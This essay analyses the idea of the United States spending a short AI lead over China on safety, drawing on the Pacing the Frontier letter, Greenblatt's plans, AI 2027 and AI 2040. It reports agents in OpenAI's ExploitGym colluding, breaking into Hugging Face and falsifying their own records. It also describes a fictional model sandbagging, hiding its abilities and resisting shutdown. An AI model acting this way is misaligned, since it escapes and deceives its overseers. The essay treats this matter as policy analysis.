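# Spending a short national AI lead on safety

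## What an AI lead is and what it means to spend it

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and Chinese companies follow close behind. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models behind the American ones "by several months or more". Some people want the United States to spend this lead on safety, by developing AI more slowly than it could while it is still ahead. Others would lengthen the lead first, or keep developing AI as fast as possible. Still others think no lead is long enough and would hold out for an agreement with China.

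The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a failure of alignment may not show until a system gets more autonomy or ability. A company can therefore test a misaligned model and find nothing wrong.

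*Recursive self-improvement* means AI models doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In a June 2026 article about a post by Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), Scientific American used the phrase for the point at which AI can design and build its successors with little human input. It is easier to treat it as a matter of degree, since models already write much of the code at the leading companies. People worry that if each generation speeds up work on the next, those in charge will have less time to check each one.

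*Pacing* means deliberately developing more capable AI below the fastest possible speed, without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that outside evaluators should confirm that companies have made their models safe. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called the word vague and offered a stricter version. Under it, the government would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed a threshold would have reasons to move chips and staff into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

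*Spending* a lead, or *burning* it, is narrower than pacing. It means that the leader slows down alone while still ahead of the follower and uses the time for safety. If all developers slow down by agreement, the gaps between them can stay the same, in which case no one has spent a lead.

### Measuring a lead in months

A lead is the number of months a follower needs, at its present pace, to match what the leader can do now. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points. That gap is equal to four months, and is roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

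This comparison is between open and closed models, so it doesn't measure China against the United States. It does show why people measure leads in months. A policymaker can use a four-month gap to estimate how long she has, whereas an eight-point gap on an index shows only how much better one model is. Any figure of this kind records how quickly followers caught up in the past, and they may be quicker or slower next time. It also covers only the models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model to itself is further ahead than its public scores suggest.

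### The most a leader can spend

Suppose a leader and a follower are both working toward a dangerous capability, such as a model that could run AI research without human help. The leader needs M months to reach it at full speed, and the follower needs M + L months, where L is the lead. If the leader takes extra months along the way, it still arrives first as long as they total less than L. If they total exactly L, the two arrive together, so L is the most the leader can spend without falling behind.

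If M = 12 and L = 6, the leader arrives in month 12 at full speed and the follower arrives in month 18. The leader could pause for six months now and then work at full speed, work for almost a year and then wait six months just short of the threshold, or work at two-thirds of full speed throughout. With any of these options, or a mix of them, the leader arrives in month 18.

If the leader prefers a steady slowdown, the slowest speed it can afford is M ÷ (M + L) of full speed. With a six-month lead, that works out as follows:

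| Months to the threshold at full speed (M) | Slowest steady speed that still ties with the follower |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 67% |
| 24 | 80% |
| 36 | 86% |

A six-month lead allows a larger cut in speed when the threshold is near than when it is far away. A leader that starts slowing three years away from it can give up only a seventh of its speed.

Nothing the leader does in this example changes when the follower reaches the dangerous capability, so someone will have it by month 18 at the latest. Spending a lead can therefore delay the danger by at most L months. A delay of years would require slowing the follower too.

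The budget is probably smaller than L in practice. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company spends most of its lead on a pause but keeps some because it will need a margin to proceed safely afterwards. If its lead is six months and it reserves two, it has four to spend. L is also an estimate. If a leader believes its lead is six months when it is really three, and spends five, it will finish two months behind the follower.

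The calculation also assumes that the follower's speed stays the same whatever the leader does. A follower that relies partly on copying the leader will slow down when the leader does, which increases the budget. If the follower steals the leader's best model or gets more chips, the budget shrinks.

The timing of a slowdown doesn't change the total, but it may greatly affect how useful each month is. The roadmap's default is to save the pause until AI models are good enough to automate both AI research and safety research, on the reasoning that more capable models can do more of the safety work per month. However, the company must first build those models and keep them under control, so it has to accept some of the danger before the pause begins.

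### A country's lead and a company's lead

The American lead over China is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The leading company's lead is the gap between its best model and that of its nearest rival anywhere, which is usually another American company. So the company's lead can't be longer than the country's, and it is usually shorter.

Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of the next American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it slows down alone, its domestic rival passes it after two months and continues at full speed. The rival then builds the dangerous capability in month 14, instead of the more careful company building it in month 12. The country can spend the full six months only if every American company less than six months behind the leader also slows down, by agreement or because the government requires it.

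That is why the companies themselves say they can't solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. The experts in Nolan's report made the same point about AI. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

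### Uses for the time

People who want to spend the lead propose different ways to do it. One is to slow development so that everyone outside the companies can catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" around new capability levels. In cybersecurity, for instance, that would mean fixing the flaws that a new model can find before attackers have a similar one.

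The company can also spend its lead on checking alignment. It delays building the next model while researchers examine the current one for hidden misbehaviour and fix what they find.

The remaining use of a lead is negotiation. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead partly to gain leverage in managing the risks of automated AI research. A country that is ahead can offer to slow down if the other side accepts the same limits. A company can slow down and test its models in the same months, but a country that has spent its lead that way has less to bargain with.

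### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, most of this concerned only specialists. Then in July of that year, OpenAI's AI agents, models that use software tools on their own, broke into another company's computer systems.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software through a given flaw. To prove success, the agent has to bring back a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research model, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in.

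The fullest outside account of what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that a shared software repository let them leave messages for other agents. On July 8 one agent set up what became the main message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI had not built one.

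That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs and learn how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon one of them could run its own code on Hugging Face's machines. Around 700 agents took part. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, even though their recorded reasoning showed they recognised it as outside their task. About 7% of the agents in METR's dataset also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in what looked like small tests.

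Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Early reports described it as two models stealing the answers to a test. But according to METR, hundreds of agents were working together, and they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

METR's evidence is unusually good for an event inside a private company, but it has limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far too much to read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing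 important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. They also left out related incidents that began in May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

So the incident is strong evidence that a leading company could not reliably control its agents in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about how bad a failure by a more capable model would be. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Altman said it forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company now watches its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. IFP noted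 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less involved incidents, which makes it harder to blame the incident entirely on one careless company.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 by the next day and 1,300 by August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one count on the first evening, the signatories made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff.

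The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society might therefore need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing the whole frontier together. The letter ends with one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

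The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now or the United States to slow down alone, and they set no threshold or date for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures work, signed while saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that there should be a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger. IFP judged that there was some evidence that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but that the claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good answer rested more on qualitative argument.

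Strictly speaking, then, the people who signed the letter called for the ability to coordinate the pace of AI development, starting from the premise that slowing down alone is difficult. The letter still raised the question of extra time with governments. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that in September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction, and that within days Amodei had published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had all backed it. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators in, and left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies and governments.

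## The case for spending the lead on safety

Supporters of spending a lead on safety argue that it gives developers time to fix a new AI model. Researchers may find faults in the model, and some take months to fix. A company with no lead must either leave such a fault in place or fall behind rivals that may be less careful, while a company six months ahead can stop to fix it and still finish first. Supporters say the best time to use the lead is just before AI models take over building their successors, because a mistake then may be impossible to undo.

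### Why a careful developer needs spare months

An early version of the argument comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 2017 Soares listed problems that might make a team building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can learn and reason across most subjects) stop and redesign much of its work. He later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He and Yudkowsky expected such problems to add a lot of time to development, so a careful team would lose to a careless one unless it started well ahead. They concluded that the world needed an AGI developer that took safety very seriously, kept its methods secret and could hope for a lead of more than a year.

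Soares imagined a company, DeepAI, that could have a self-improving system within a year if it ignored safety. Its programmers want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something it shouldn't. But they can't read the system's thoughts, or the thoughts arise from many scattered parts, so they have to rebuild much of the system before any alarm will work. They might also try to stop it from thinking about how to deceive people, and find that it can no longer ask clarifying questions. Or they might discover that its goals differ from theirs, but the only way they know to change its goals requires large amounts of training data that don't exist for the task.

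Soares expected some of these repairs to take many months. He also warned against quick patches, because if programmers keep removing the symptoms their detectors find, the detectors will eventually find nothing while the underlying fault remains. Better tests therefore don't replace spare months, since a test can only show that a repair is needed.

Soares wrote the list as a thought experiment, before language models could write out their reasoning in English. METR's investigators could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so developers today can see more of how their systems reason than DeepAI could. But Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training, which is the kind of unplanned stop Soares had in mind.

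Soares also pointed to a harder problem. Developers might look inside their system, see that it was planning to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change it. A few extra months wouldn't help them much. The case for spending a lead therefore depends on the team being able to repair the faults in the time it has.

### Greenblatt's four plans

The time available for safety depends partly on political will, meaning how many people are willing to give something up for it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possible responses to misaligned AI by how much political will each needs.

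| Plan | Time for safety work | Who has to be willing | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Rival governments, by agreement | Heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government | A focused safety effort behind a lead that the government secures |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leaders of the leading company | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
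| D | Almost none | A small team inside the company | Whatever the team can do with limited compute to make a handoff plausibly safe |

The *handoff* is the point at which people let AI models carry on the research without checking most of it themselves. Greenblatt added a Plan E for situations where companies make almost no effort on safety, and he thought the priority then was to build political will.

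Only Plans B and C involve spending a lead in the ordinary sense. Plan B calls for a lead of one to three years, but the United States is only several months ahead of China, so the government would first have to lengthen the lead. Plan C needs much less agreement, but a company whose nearest American rival is two months behind has a lead at the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt weighed how likely each plan was against how much risk it left, and still thought that people worried about misalignment should mostly work on Plans C and D. This puts a lot of responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies, who can prepare for a short pause, or for none, without waiting for a government to act.

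### Burning a lead alone

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished burning a lead from dropping out of the race. A developer that burns its lead slows down only as far as it can without falling behind, while one that drops out slows down even though others will pass it, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will.

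The advantage of spending a lead on safety is that a careful company can do it alone, without a treaty or new law. Carlsmith also worried that efforts to make everyone slow down together would concentrate power in whoever enforced the rules, a problem that a company acting alone mostly avoids.

The length of the lead limits how much time can go to safety. Carlsmith noted that the lead might not be long if everyone is racing, even if some are racing to get a lead they can spend on safety later. If two careful companies both race for this reason, each shortens the other's lead.

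Carlsmith used made-up numbers to show why a country might stay in the race even if AI is dangerous. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first, and 60% if your rival does. If the rival is going to rush ahead anyway, you would rather be first, because the risk is lower and you would prefer the world that results if humanity survives. The argument is weaker if you are the less careful of the two. So the case for spending a lead on safety depends on the leader being the safer developer, which the leader would have to show by using the time for safety.

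Carlsmith also responded to people who reject slowing down altogether. Some accept that, in certain realistic cases, humanity survives only if AI development slows, and he wrote that their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". He expected AI models to do much of the alignment research, but thought the amount of time they had would still matter.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

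The most detailed story of a company spending its lead is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might develop, and has two endings that split at a single decision. The leading American company in the scenario is called OpenBrain, and the leading Chinese company is called DeepCent.

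By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than people are. DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for reading its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but the evidence is circumstantial and the company's leaders fear losing to China.

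Then someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public turns against the company, and the government sets up a joint committee to oversee it. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain begins the slowdown by locking the shared memory of Agent-4's half a million copies, so they have to message one another in English. Weaker models read the messages and catch lies, which the researchers use to train a lie detector. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise fivefold. They isolate earlier versions of Agent-4, ask each one the same questions about its research, and get contradictory answers. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has learned how to shape the inner workings of AI models and has been hiding this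 so it can make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

The company then trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. It avoids training Safer-1 to make its reasoning look good. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but people can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. The researchers train many more versions, compare each one's reasoning with what they intended, and adjust the training until it works. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can read.

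This takes about three months, which is longer than the lead. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain recovers only because it has more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, and by February OpenBrain is ahead again.

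The scenario didn't assume that a two-month lead would be enough. The leading company could spend its whole lead because it also had spare compute, which a lead measured in months doesn't include. Without that compute, it would have had to stop earlier or accept falling behind. The government could combine the companies as quickly as it did only because their leaders cooperated and joined the new project.

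Other parts of the story also go well for OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a model scheming in this way. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variation on the scenario, raises the possibility that a model like Agent-4 would resist a shutdown. It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only a month behind, which would halve the time it could spend before one passed it.

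The slowdown also doesn't make the follower more careful. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. When OpenBrain's researchers reach superintelligence in April 2028, some of them beg for more time to check it, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. According to an appendix to the scenario, the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

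### Plans B, C and C+ in *AI 2040*

The same group did make a recommendation in July 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It favors Plan A, an international deal that would spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* also describes what the United States might do without a deal, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) sets out these alternatives in detail. Greenblatt is one of *AI 2040*'s six authors, but its plan letters don't quite match those in his earlier scheme.

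In Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the leading company slows down for at least a month and the government doesn't regulate. In the scenario, the President promises strong rules and spends a year talking to China and the companies. A deal fails because China wants to inspect American datacentres and the United States refuses. Just before it fully automates AI research, the leading company reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the companies tell the President that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move faster than China, so work resumes.

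The authors judged this better than racing at full speed, but still a bad plan. They thought a few months would be too little time for small, rushed safety teams that are too optimistic about their own work.

Plan C+ adds domestic regulation that slows American companies by at least two months, along with measures such as export controls. The pause in Plan C fails partly because a domestic rival can overtake the leader while it slows down. Rules that bind every American company prevent this.

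Plan B goes much further. The United States merges its main AI projects into one that the President ultimately controls, sabotages China's AI projects, and uses the longer lead for safety. One version relies on cyberattacks and supply chain disruption, and another includes physical attacks. In the story, the two countries move from hacking to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President's advisers want him to either hand control to AI systems or escalate towards war.

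The authors had "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It could provide more time than Plan C, but it brings a high risk of war. A government might also carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown, which would leave the world with all the dangers of a race and more concentrated power.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated that getting from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over would take about 1.1 years under Plan C, 1.5 under C+ and two to three under B, compared with one year in a full-speed race. The five authors who gave odds thought each of these plans less likely than the race, putting Plan B at 8 to 15%, Plan C at 10 to 20% and C+ at 8 to 25%.

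### Four ways to slow American companies

In *AI 2040*, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. A month later, after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project suggested that starting at home might be better. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways the government could slow American companies. The group had worked on them for less than a week and called them tentative. The government could lift the limits if China was about to take the lead. The group would start with the simplest method, then use either compute shares or a waiting period, and work towards the hardest.

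The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would forbid companies from making their best models more capable, including models they use only internally. It could enforce this by allowing companies to use their chips only for *inference* (running finished models) for outside customers. Any other chips would sit idle, so no company could train a new frontier model. The group thought the government could do this today with almost no preparation.

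Companies could partly get around a pause by generating training data early and saving it, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The strict version also leaves no compute for safety research inside the companies, which makes it a poor way to spend a lead. The group meant it only as a stopgap until better rules were ready.

Setting minimum shares of compute for other uses would let some training continue. For example, the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that, by estimates he cited, the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and development. He proposed something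 like 10% instead.

Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check how the companies used their chips. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient. A company could cheat on the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data, or by training on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both.

The safety share is harder to police, because most research contributes to both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for the work, and its competitors would get the benefit for free. However, a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, and those experiments would then reveal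 less about its real models. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, see what the companies produced, and raise it to 25% later.

Even if companies were honest, some published safety research would help to improve capabilities. The group's model assumed that this would be worth an extra 5% of compute, which doubles the effective share. The government would therefore need to measure how fast models were actually improving and adjust the shares. A company could hide its progress by training a model to do badly on the tests. Auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether its scores jumped, or by using AI to search the company's work for evidence of such training.

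Under a *waiting period*, companies could use a new model for AI research only once it reached a certain age, such as nine months. A nine-month wait would keep researchers three generations behind if their company builds a much better model every three months, but only half a generation behind if a new generation takes 18 months. The rule therefore has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest, and the group hoped that people who doubt recursive self-improvement would accept it because they would expect it to affect them little.

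The waiting period would also probably let the public use a new model before that model helped build the next one. It would delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies could too easily abuse them by labeling ordinary research as safety work. Companies might also argue about a model's age. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out in *AI 2027* that developers keep updating and retraining models, so it's often unclear when training has finished.

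The remaining method is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would lead to a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below the limit. The group's example is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

This is a very high limit. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them failed would be about 42%. The group acknowledged that the limit was high, and noted that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and thought that even this could be very hard to reach during rapid AI progress.

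The group preferred a risk ceiling to the other methods if the government could run it well, because companies would benefit from anything that made them safer. A company that found its model trying to corrupt its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a compute limit would only make the company continue more slowly. A ceiling would also slow companies most when the danger was greatest, while fixed compute shares would provide most of the extra time earlier, when models are weaker and less useful for safety research.

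But the ceiling is also the easiest method to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove in either case because the result depends on judgement. Assessors can also miss slow-building harms, such as the help a foreign rival gets from copying a more capable model. They would also be starting almost from scratch, because METR's existing report on the risks at AI companies gives no numerical estimates.

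The group was confident that strong limits would be worthwhile by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median estimates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some wanted to start limiting companies immediately, while others thought this would be neutral or only slightly helpful, but all of them supported trying mild limits now. One reason not to save the whole lead for the last moment is that the government might change its mind while it waits, or might agree that companies have reached the milestone only after they have passed it.

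A badly designed slowdown could also make a later one harder. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that a country might use up its lead and its political support for a pause while companies go on buying chips. When the pause ended, those companies could train with much more compute than before, and AI might improve even faster than if nobody had slowed down. According to the post, a crude slowdown is still probably better than none, but the difference between a crude slowdown and a well-managed one is larger.

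## The case for lengthening the lead first

Several months may not be enough time to fix a dangerous model, so some people want the United States to get further ahead before it slows down much. Plan B in *AI 2040* would do this partly by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefer trade restrictions, mainly ones that cut off China's supply of advanced chips. They argue that democracies can safely be cautious only while they are ahead.

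### Two years ahead, six months for safety

Amodei explained the idea in early 2025 in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close to the best American ones. The interviewer asked how Amodei, who had warned about AI races, came to support *export controls*, government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to other countries.

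Amodei answered that if the United States and China are level, each has good reason to go as fast as it can, because AI has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American AI safety laws were arguing that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". The only way he saw to have both safety rules and the lead was to build a margin first. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

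A country can widen its lead by building faster or by holding its rival back. Building faster leaves less time for caution. Amodei thought some acceleration would be necessary, but he preferred export controls because they widen the gap without making American developers hurry. He didn't expect them to stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands of chips, since some smuggling was inevitable, but he thought they could stop one from getting a million. He thought China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, which was too late to matter because he expected the critical period to come by 2030.

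In Amodei's example, the United States spends a quarter of its lead, which would be about six weeks if the lead were six months. Soares expected some repairs to take many months.

Amodei said the plan was a guess and might be futile. He was more hopeful about competition among Western companies, because one law can bind them all, while nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. He thought two rival superpowers would hold back only if they had truly compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. He said people who wanted a pause should make producing that evidence their top priority.

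### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published a fuller version of the argument, *2028*, which describes two possible futures for the year 2028. The company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of military power by then.

In one scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, the US government has kept its controls unchanged or loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap, good-enough systems abroad.

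The United States has far more compute than China, and Anthropic blamed two loopholes for the US lead still being so short. The first is access to American chips, which Chinese companies smuggle in or rent in foreign datacentres. Renting is possible because US export law covers chip sales but not remote access. The second is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

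Anthropic proposed closing both loopholes. The government would spend more on enforcing the chip rules, extend them to remote access, and tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. Congress would clarify that this kind of distillation is illegal, and American companies would share what they learn about it with one another and the government. Anthropic expected the chip measures to help limit distillation too, because distilling a model effectively takes a certain amount of compute. It also wanted the government to promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers would have fewer customers.

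Anthropic had argued for chip controls for some time. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 the company was still asking for tighter controls and warning that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly through distillation. So two months after it proposed a lead of one to two years, Anthropic thought the lead was shrinking. It had said only that a lead of that length "may be possible" and showed no calculation for the figure.

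Anthropic also claimed that AI would be less safe if Chinese models were level with American ones or just behind. Companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, it noted that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government testing centre had also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

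These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies have weaker safeguards, but they don't show that a close race is the cause. The DeepSeek test measured whether a model helps people do harm, which is a different problem from a model acting against its developers. A long lead over China would not end the race among American companies.

Anthropic wanted the lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, strengthen their cyber defences and gain influence over China. But it didn't say how much of the 12-to-24-month lead to spend on developing AI more slowly. In its favourable scenario, American companies are still releasing models with sudden large gains in ability in 2028.

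### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Four months later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei did call for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

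Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. Trying to fix such misbehavior then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do these things, so researchers can study the misbehavior directly. He believed that if developers used an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

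The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* delays its pause until models can do more of the safety research. Amodei's argument requires only that the models be worth studying, so he can favour slowing down sooner.

His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as METR's staff, get much the same access as employees. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would also make a slowdown verifiable.
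2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Coordination with China and other authoritarian governments.** According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a conservative outlet, Amodei wants any such agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic.

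Companies made the most progress on embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House recommended similar steps in an accord with AI companies. Coordination among companies is harder. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointed out in September that the industry hadn't agreed on what a "paced" company would limit, which could be its models' abilities, its use of compute, or the way it divides resources between new and existing models. They also noted that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating, and that Donald Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown.

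### How far the United States can slow down

Amodei wrote that any slowdown that doesn't include China should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He expected those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they got through safely anyway, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

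This is the same limit as L in the earlier calculation and is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the United States spent only a quarter of its lead, as in his ChinaTalk example, a one-year slowdown would require a four-year lead.

Amodei therefore combined the slowdown with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to datacentres abroad. Shultz adds that Amodei wanted action against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies.

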